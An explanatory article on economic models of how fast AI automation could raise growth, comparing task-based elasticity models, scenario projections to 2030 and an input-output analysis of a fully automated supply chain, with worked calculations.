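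The evidence for the earlier date is largely AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks, which Bayesian Investor expects to carry over to physical ones. Jones warns that self-driving cars are still spreading gradually, more than 20 years after a successful desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

Bayesian Investor also claims, too strongly, that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck. If robots did all the work and energy became scarce instead, the same formula would apply to energy, and σ would determine how much scarce energy limited output. But energy supply can grow much faster than the human population, so the limit would rise faster.

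A fixed set of tasks also seems to leave no room for an economy to drop a slow task altogether, as with horseshoeing. Jones and Tonetti partly address this by defining tasks broadly. They treat tilling the soil as one task, and the ox, the plough and the satellite-guided tractor as successive ways to do it. Similarly, a car is a better way to move people, and horseshoeing was never a separate task. This works only if the listed tasks are broad enough, and the ChatGPT lists include some as narrow as installing a windscreen.

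Neither Coey nor Bayesian Investor disputes that σ is below one.

### What faster automation would require

Epoch AI's GATE model also combines tasks with a single constant elasticity. Unlike Jones and Tonetti's model, it makes automation depend on computing power. Investors pay for chips and AI research, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and the additional output funds more investment. In 2025 work for Epoch AI, Potlogea and Ho found that automating about 30% of tasks can raise growth above 20% a year.

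This is compatible with a σ of 0.3. If AI takes over 30% of all work and the displaced workers all move to the remaining work, the ceiling on output rises by a factor of 1.67 with σ at 0.3, and by 2.04 with σ at 0.5. An economy growing by 20% a year would use up the first increase in just under three years and the second in about four. Partial automation can therefore produce very fast growth for a short time, but that growth continues only if AI keeps taking over new tasks.

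For the ceiling to rise by 20% a year with σ at 0.3, AI would have to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks every year, far above any rate in the historical record. Jones and Tonetti put the historical rate at 1.7% for US private business and 4.2% for the computer industry. Expecting GATE's growth rates therefore means expecting AI to spread across the whole economy about three times as fast as automation has in the fastest industry.

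The two models also treat investment differently. Jones and Tonetti fix it at 20% of output, with 5% of capital wearing out each year. At 3% growth, this sustains a capital stock worth 2.5 years of output. At 20% growth, it sustains only 0.2/(0.20 + 0.05), or 0.8 years of output, so each unit of output would have to use less than a third as much capital. To keep the ratio at 2.5, investment would have to rise to 62.5% of output. GATE lets investment rise when expected returns are high, which makes fast growth easier to sustain. Rapidly improving machines would also help, because the same spending would buy more capacity.

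Research feedback can raise growth further. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build a model of the kind Coey asks for, in which separate research sectors benefit from one another's discoveries and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they assume that AI automates all software research and 5% of research elsewhere, and output approaches infinity within six years.

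They find that bottlenecks do not change this result as long as AI takes over further research tasks fast enough. GATE differs from Jones and Tonetti on the same condition for production tasks, so the disagreement about speed remains unsettled but now concerns research.

### Why sector-level estimates can be so low

At the other extreme, Acemoglu uses Hulten's theorem, multiplying the share of the economy that AI affects by the average cost savings. Jones and Tonetti report that he finds an increase in productivity growth of less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices, but not his treatment of bottlenecks, and arrived at 0.7 points, about seven times as much.

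Filippucci, Gal and Schief made sector-level projections for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2024 and 2025. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes their results as of the same order as a 1.6% gain in GDP by 2030. Acemoglu's estimate is slightly below that figure. The OECD's totals therefore stayed in the low range even with the economy divided into sectors. However, the OECD's and Acemoglu's projections also differ in other assumptions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of sectoral detail.

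The formulas that Baqaee and Farhi use for past shocks can be used to calculate how large that effect could be. Suppose AI affects one group of industries, and customers treat that group's products and all other products as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

| Change caused by AI | Hulten's theorem | Sectors, workers can move | Sectors, workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|
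| Costs fall by 15% in 5% of the economy | +0.82% | +0.79% | +0.76% |
| Productivity doubles in half of the economy | +41% | +37% | +33% |

In the first row, sectoral detail lowers the gain by less than a tenth. Checking the 5% and the 15% would improve such an estimate more than adding that detail. In the second row, the reduction is still at most a fifth. Bottlenecks between sectors are decisive only when AI makes some products many times cheaper, and the low estimates assume that it won't.

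They are therefore poor evidence against explosive growth. Acemoglu's figure follows from the assumption that AI will make a modest difference to a modest share of tasks within ten years. It does not show what would happen if AI could do all remote work.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues vary these assumptions within one model, in a paper published in September 2026 by the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic. They set σ at 0.5 and compare each scenario with an economy without AI, but they do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

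| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% |
| Substantial | +8.3% |
| Extreme | +32% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP grows by 15% a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, since a software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician. Wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations than they would be without AI and 34% higher in other occupations, as we would expect when the work that AI cannot do becomes the scarce input.

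All this happens with the same elasticity as in Barnett's pessimistic scenario. A 32% gain is well below the ceiling. With σ at 0.5, unlimited AI labour would need to take over only 13% of all work to produce that gain if all the displaced workers moved to other work, or 24% if none did.

Bottlenecks limit output more in this model than its σ suggests, because Korinek and colleagues apply σ to single performances of a task, such as the review of one contract, as well as to different tasks. If AI reviews half of all contracts almost for free, firms cannot make up for the cost of reviewing the other half by having AI review many more contracts of the kind it already handles. AI has to be adopted for the other half too. Slow adoption therefore limits output in the same way as a task that AI cannot do.

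Research adds little by 2030, well under 1% of labour productivity even in the extreme scenario, because physical tasks still slow it down. The researchers call this a likely lower bound, since they leave out much of the feedback between research and automation that Davidson and colleagues study. (Anton Korinek is an author of both papers.)

They also leave out advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. Without robots, growth could not stay at explosive rates for long after that. If cognitive work makes up 34% to 50% of the economy, output with full reallocation could reach at most 2.3 to 4 times today's level. Starting from output 32% above today's, growth of 30% a year would reach that limit in about two to four years.

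Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so weak effects in today's statistics are compatible with both the modest scenario and the early stages of the extreme one. The researchers also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. The median answers produced a result close to the substantial scenario.

### The projections side by side

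Barnett's optimistic scenario is included for comparison.

| Projection | Parts of the economy | Elasticity | Work that AI or machines take over | Does output or research feed back? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett, optimistic | Two kinds of work | 10 | All remote work (34%) | No | More than tenfold output |
| Acemoglu | Tasks, added up by Hulten's theorem | Not needed | A small share in ten years | No | Under 0.1 points a year |
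| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Many tasks, two groups of occupations | 0.5 | Almost half of cognitive work by 2030 | Weakly | 15% growth in 2030 |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | Many tasks | 0.3, later 0.2 | About 2% of remaining tasks a year at first | Yes | About 2.6% growth by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer pace | Many tasks | 0.3, later 0.2 | About 4% of remaining tasks a year at first | Yes | 13% growth by 2040, over 30% before 2050 |
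| GATE, Potlogea and Ho | Many tasks | One constant value | About 30% of tasks | Yes | Above 20% growth |
| Davidson and colleagues | Several research sectors | Result survives bottlenecks if automation is fast | All software research, 5% of other research | Yes | Output heads for infinity within six years |

In these projections, a higher elasticity does not always mean faster growth. The two rows for Jones and Tonetti have the same σ but very different results. The extreme scenario for 2030 has a higher σ than either, but its growth is slower than the rate the computer-pace simulation eventually reaches.

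### Scope against elasticity

The ceiling with full reallocation makes it possible to compare the two directly. The table assumes unlimited AI labour and no other technical progress.

| Share of work AI can do | Ceiling, σ = 0.2 | Ceiling, σ = 0.5 | Ceiling, σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 1.7 | 2.3 | 8 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 4 | 32 |
| 75% | 5.7 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 90% | 18 | 100 | 100,000 |

With σ at 0.5, widening AI's scope from remote work (34% of all work) to 90% of all work raises the ceiling from 2.3 to 100 times today's output. Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 while keeping the scope at 34% raises the ceiling only from 1.7 to 2.3 times. The elasticity matters more as it approaches one, as the right-hand column shows, but most measured values for capital and labour are well below one.

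Growth of 30% a year for a decade would raise output 13.8-fold. For the ceiling to allow that, AI would have to do at least 88% of all work if σ is 0.2, 73% if it is 0.5, and 41% if it is 0.8. Even if no task could replace any other, 93% would be enough, provided the whole workforce moved to the remaining 7% of tasks.

Whether displaced workers move to the remaining tasks deserves as much attention as σ. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, reports an illustration from Jones's article in that journal. If AI replaced all cognitive labour and this made up half of all inputs, GDP would rise by only 19%. This matches the ceiling for σ = 0.2 when the displaced inputs do nothing else. If all of them moved to the remaining tasks, the same σ would allow a rise of 138%.

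The actual result would probably lie between the two figures, closer to the lower one if AI spreads in a few years and closer to the higher one if people have decades to retrain. A fast transition therefore raises growth by automating more work each year but lowers it by leaving more people out of work. Both effects are already large in the extreme scenario for 2030, in which nearly a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed.

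## How fast could a fully automated supply chain grow?

In most models with bottlenecks, people still do at least some of the work. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts, Damon Binder of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He models the US economy as 398 industries that buy from one another, and he holds technology fixed. No industry can replace one purchased input with another, so the elasticity of substitution between those inputs is zero. The modelled economy still doubles in about a year.

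### The von Neumann growth rate

The model is built on the US input-output table for 2017, with companion tables of the machines and buildings that each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.)

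If machines also do the work, growth depends on how fast the existing equipment can make more equipment. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest growth possible when an economy reinvests all its output. In its simplest form, the calculation starts from

x = Ax + (δ+g)Kx.

- x lists the annual output of each industry.
- A records what industries use up in production. One entry might be the dollars of steel that go into each dollar of cars.
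- K records the equipment and buildings that an industry must hold to produce a dollar of output a year.
- δ (delta) is the fraction of that equipment that wears out each year.
- g is the growth rate, which is the same for every industry.

To produce output x, industries use up Ax of their own products and hold Kx of equipment. They must replace δKx of that equipment every year, and to grow at rate g they must add another gKx. If consumers get nothing, these three uses account for all output.

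Moving Ax to the left gives (I−A)x = (δ+g)Kx, where I is the identity matrix. The growth rate is then

g = 1/μ − δ,

where μ (mu) is the largest eigenvalue of (I−A)^(−1)K. It measures how much equipment the whole supply chain needs per unit of output when the industries are in the best proportions for growth. The less equipment they need, the faster the economy can copy itself.

Take an economy with two industries, materials and machines. Materials producers use up 30 cents of materials per dollar of output, and machine makers use up 40 cents. For each dollar of annual output, materials producers need $1.40 of machines and machine makers need $0.80. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. If x_1 is the output of materials and x_2 the output of machines,

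x_1 = 0.3x_1 + 0.4x_2

x_2 = (0.1+g)(1.4x_1 + 0.8x_2).

The first equation requires $40 billion of materials for every $70 billion of machines. At that scale the two industries hold 1.4 × 40 + 0.8 × 70, or $112 billion of machines. They replace $11.2 billion of these each year, which leaves $58.8 billion of the $70 billion for expansion, so g is 58.8/112, or 0.525. This rate compounds continuously, as Binder's do, so output rises by 69% over a year and doubles in 1.3 years.

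The same two industries could also grow slowly. Suppose they produce $100 billion of materials and $20 billion of machines a year, and consumers buy the $62 billion of materials that the industries don't use. The economy then has $156 billion of machines and adds only $4.4 billion a year, a growth rate of 2.8%. It could grow much faster by making more machines, but today nobody would be free to operate them. Binder says this is why people now consume about four fifths of what they produce.

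An aggregate model with a single industry would project slower growth for this economy. At its present mix of industries, the economy produces $120 billion, uses up $38 billion and holds $156 billion of machines. If it reinvested everything, the aggregate model would put its growth rate at (120 − 38)/156 − 0.1, or 0.43, instead of 0.525. That model leaves out the shift towards machine-making, which needs less equipment than producing materials.

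In the US data, splitting the economy into more industries also raises projected growth, but by about a tenth at most. Binder's growth rate before he adds the cost of robots and computing is 0.61 a year with 398 industries and 0.57 with 71. An international table with 45 industries gives 0.54 for the United States, but it also uses different data on capital.

### Doubling times for the United States

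Replacing workers requires investment in robots and computers. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, because it hardly ever stops. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers if matching a human brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s. On 9 May 2026, he recalibrated the robot and computing sectors to make them more realistic, which moderately lowered his growth rates.

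The table shows doubling times in years as he adds each cost. In the "emergency" column, all plants run day and night with realistic stops for maintenance. The last column is a theoretical maximum with no stops.

| | Present plant hours | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| With robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| With costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
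| With construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| With consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Output grows faster than the threshold of 30% a year, at which it doubles in about 2.6 years, in every case but one. The exception includes all the costs and assumes plants run for their present hours, and output still grows by 26% a year.

In a more pessimistic case, robot bodies cost ten times as much and each digital worker needs ten times as much computing power. The doubling time then rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years, at present plant hours and before the other costs. The growth rate falls by two fifths in Binder's own figures, from 0.56 to 0.33, although he writes in his later article that a tenfold cost increase would not affect growth significantly. He also relies on an estimate of the brain's computation with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase may not be the worst case.

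Resource depletion slows growth mostly through oil and gas. Equipping an economy four times as large would largely exhaust oil reserves, and oil has no easy substitute. Metals matter less. Copper does become harder to mine, as average ore grades have fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%, and Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would need about 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne. But aluminium could replace copper in many uses.

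If plants run emergency hours and we count the cost of robots and computing but no other costs, the growth rate is 0.79. An economy powered entirely by nuclear plants at projected 2030 costs would grow at 0.50, and one powered by solar panels with four hours of battery storage would grow at 0.45. Four hours of storage would not last a winter night, so an economy with a reliable solar grid would grow even more slowly.

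The milder penalty in the third row of the table lowers growth only from 0.79 to 0.70. If construction delays and consumption reduced the nuclear and solar rates in the same proportion as they reduce the rates in the table, the economy would grow by roughly 23–25% a year. Giving up fossil fuels could thus bring a fully automated economy just below the threshold for explosive growth.

Construction delays matter in a fast-growing economy because they tie up resources that could be growing elsewhere. At a growth rate of 0.8 per year, those resources could have grown about fivefold in two years. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Builders add materials gradually, so the materials wait, on average, about half the construction time. The table uses an average delay of six months for structures and one month for equipment.

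Consumption reduces growth the most. Binder uses a standard model of saving, in which people weigh consuming now against consuming more later, and growth falls by almost half. He argues that competition could push reinvestment higher. If one country reinvested everything and an equally large rival reinvested only half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

These results hold production methods fixed, and companies chose today's methods when labour was expensive. The US table for 1947 implies a growth rate more than twice as high as the 2017 table does, because factories then used more workers and less equipment. If robots made labour cheap, some older methods might become profitable again. In this model, easier substitution between labour and equipment therefore speeds up growth, but growth can be fast without it.

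Doubling physical output is also not the same as doubling GDP. On the fastest path, construction's share of output rises from 4.7% to 19.5% and machinery's from 1.1% to 17.1%. Binder doesn't convert physical growth into GDP growth, because prices would change too much for the conversion to be meaningful. He expects demand for physical goods to last a while, since giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output.

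### Getting there from today's economy

The doubling times apply to an economy that already consists mainly of heavy industry. To estimate how long today's economy would take to reach that point, Binder uses a 71-industry version of the model in which a planner decides where to invest and consumption cannot fall below today's level. Binder measures the economy's overall size by electricity, because every industry needs it and power plants take a lot of equipment to build.

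With full reinvestment, no construction delays and plants running day and night, electricity output doubles in 2.4 years. If the economy reinvests at most half its output and construction takes six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Growth averages 17% a year during the first doubling and 35% during the second, so it becomes explosive only after several years of full automation.

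An actual economy has no planner, and investors might hesitate before switching to making machines. But companies would probably have started building robots and data centres long before AI could do everything, so the economy might begin the transition with more of the industries it needs.

### One input that only people can supply

The growth rate depends on the assumption that the economy can make everything it needs, including its workers. Suppose one task remains that only people can do, and that each unit of output requires a fixed amount of it. If h lists the hours each industry needs per unit of output and H is the total number of hours people can work, the economy must also satisfy

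h·x ≤ H.

When every industry grows at rate g, the left side also grows at g, but the right side grows only at n, the growth rate of the number of available workers. Once everyone is busy with the remaining task, g can't exceed n. If the workforce grows by 1% a year, so does the economy, however many industries the model has and however quickly machines could copy themselves.

In the two-industry example, the growth rate would fall from 0.525 to 0.01. Of every $70 billion of machines produced, the economy would need only $12.3 billion for replacement and growth. More machines would be useless without people to work alongside them, so consumers could have the rest.

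Binder replies that workers displaced from other tasks could move to those that still need people. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. The aggregate model has the same ceiling when σ is close to zero and all displaced workers move. The next table shows how long the economy would take to reach such limits at a doubling time of 2.2 years, Binder's figure for emergency hours with all costs included.

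| Share of work only people can do | Maximum expansion | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 2 |
| 20% | 5-fold | 5 |
| 5% | 20-fold | 9 |
| 1% | 100-fold | 14 |

If people still have to do a small task, explosive growth can therefore last for years until that task limits it. The times are optimistic because they leave out the transition and assume that anyone can learn the task. Binder expects that someone would probably have automated the last tasks by the time production had grown 20-fold. That may be right, but an input-output table provides no evidence for it.

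Growth also depends on which tasks still require people. Machine production can continue even if people insist on human babysitters and singers, but every industry slows down if only people can repair the power lines it depends on.

Growth is also fast in the fully automated aggregate models that Trammell and Korinek review. Modelling 398 industries helps to estimate how fast, but both kinds of model assume full automation from the start. The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

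### A graph or a pipeline?

Automating only part of the economy may be enough for rapid growth. If all output passes through one pipeline, automating a fraction X of the work can multiply output by at most 1/(1−X), the limit in the table above. In January 2026, a manufacturing engineer argued online that the economy is better understood as a network of processes linked by purchases. In that case, a part of the network that makes its own inputs could grow without the rest.

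The engineer gave the example of automated mines, smelters and factories that produce mainly for one another. They would need some things from outside, such as semiconductors, but they could grow tenfold without ten times as many doctors, lawsuits or cornfields. Factories likewise grew much faster than farms during the Industrial Revolution, though they needed workers who would otherwise have farmed, and agricultural machinery helped free those workers.

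A critic replied that a self-contained part of the economy would be hard to separate from the rest, because almost every product depends within a few steps on the same staple goods, such as steel, concrete and copper wire. To make all of these at competitive prices, the self-contained part might have to be as large as the economy of a big country. It would then include most kinds of industry, so the pipeline formula would again be roughly right.

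The engineer accepted that the network would have to be very large, and that the formula would hold until the last links were automated. But the network could be much smaller than today's manufacturing sector, most of which serves consumers. Better design could also avoid some difficult work. For example, robots struggle with flexible wires, so electric car makers already replace many of them with rigid metal parts.

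Binder's calculation partly supports both sides. The fastest-growing economy makes hardly any consumer goods, as the engineer would expect. But its heavy industries still buy from a wide range of suppliers, all of which Binder assumes are automated too.

A part of the economy that is not quite self-contained could still grow for a long time. If it initially used 1% of the world's supply of some outside input, it could grow 100-fold before using the whole supply, even if that supply never increased. With a doubling time of one year, that would take between six and seven years.

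Such growth might barely affect world output at first. Suppose the automated part starts at 0.1% of the world economy and doubles every year while the rest stays the same size. World output then grows by less than 2% in the fifth year, 20% in the ninth and 34% in the tenth, when growth first becomes explosive.

### Would semiconductors hold everything up?

Chips are the most commonly cited example of an input that would be hard to scale up in an automated economy. One of the two reasons in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* is that advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which weigh 180 tons, cost about $300 million each and come from a single company, ASML.

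The other is yield, the percentage of finished chips that work. Making a chip takes thousands of steps that interact in ways nobody fully understands, and contamination, slight drift in the equipment or variations in materials can cause defects. Even a perfect analyst would have to run real wafers, the silicon discs chips are made on, to see where defects appear. A wafer can take around three months to pass through an advanced plant, so this learning is slow, although many plants could run tests at once.

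Chips make up so little of the equipment an automated economy needs that Binder doubts they would be the limit on growth. Data centres account for only 0.5% of output on the fastest path in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. As with gas in Germany, though, a low share doesn't prove that a shortage would be harmless.

His method for construction delays gives a better test. At a growth rate of 0.59, a three-year wait for chip-making capacity would multiply the resources tied up in it by about six. The tenfold increase in robot and computing costs is larger, and it lowers growth on emergency hours from 0.79 to 0.46. So if chip production can expand with enough money and a few years' notice, the wait for new capacity would slow a mature automated economy but not stop it.

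Fast growth is more doubtful in the early years. Chip production would have to grow from today's level, with today's number of lithography machines, and more spending might not speed up a single supplier very much. Binder concedes that his transition model could miss such a bottleneck because it groups chips with other products. Even the 398-industry table counts spending in dollars, so it can't show that a certain machine comes from only one company.

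### How much labour does AI's supply chain still need?

Another proposal is to measure how much AI depends on human work today. An AI company may have few employees, but it buys chips, electricity and buildings from firms that have many. The measure would add up the labour at every stage, from chip design to power generation.

An input-output table makes this possible. If l lists the wages that each industry pays per dollar of output, the total labour content of each product is

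l(I−A−δK)^(−1),

which includes the work of suppliers, of their suppliers, and of the people who replace worn-out equipment.

Suppose an AI company spends 10% of its revenue on wages and 50% on suppliers, and the suppliers spend 30% of theirs on wages and 40% on one another's products. Counting wages throughout the supply chain, labour accounts for 0.3/(1−0.4), or 50%, of the suppliers' revenue and 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 35%, of the AI company's. The company's own payroll is less than a third of that total. No full estimate for the actual AI industry appears to exist.

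The idea comes from a comparison with land in the Industrial Revolution. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson attribute much of Britain's faster growth around 1800 to its declining dependence on land. Population, wages and capital all rose, which should have made land scarce and expensive, but rents hardly changed. This was probably because steam engines burned coal, which takes far less land to produce than wood or horse feed. If AI is making the economy less dependent on labour in the same way, the labour content of its supply chain should be falling.

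A single low figure would not be enough, because a task can be both cheap and essential. The trend in hours would be more informative. With a workforce growing by 1% a year, an industry that already employed everyone available could keep growing by 30% a year only if the human hours needed per unit of output, including suppliers' hours, fell by about 22% a year.
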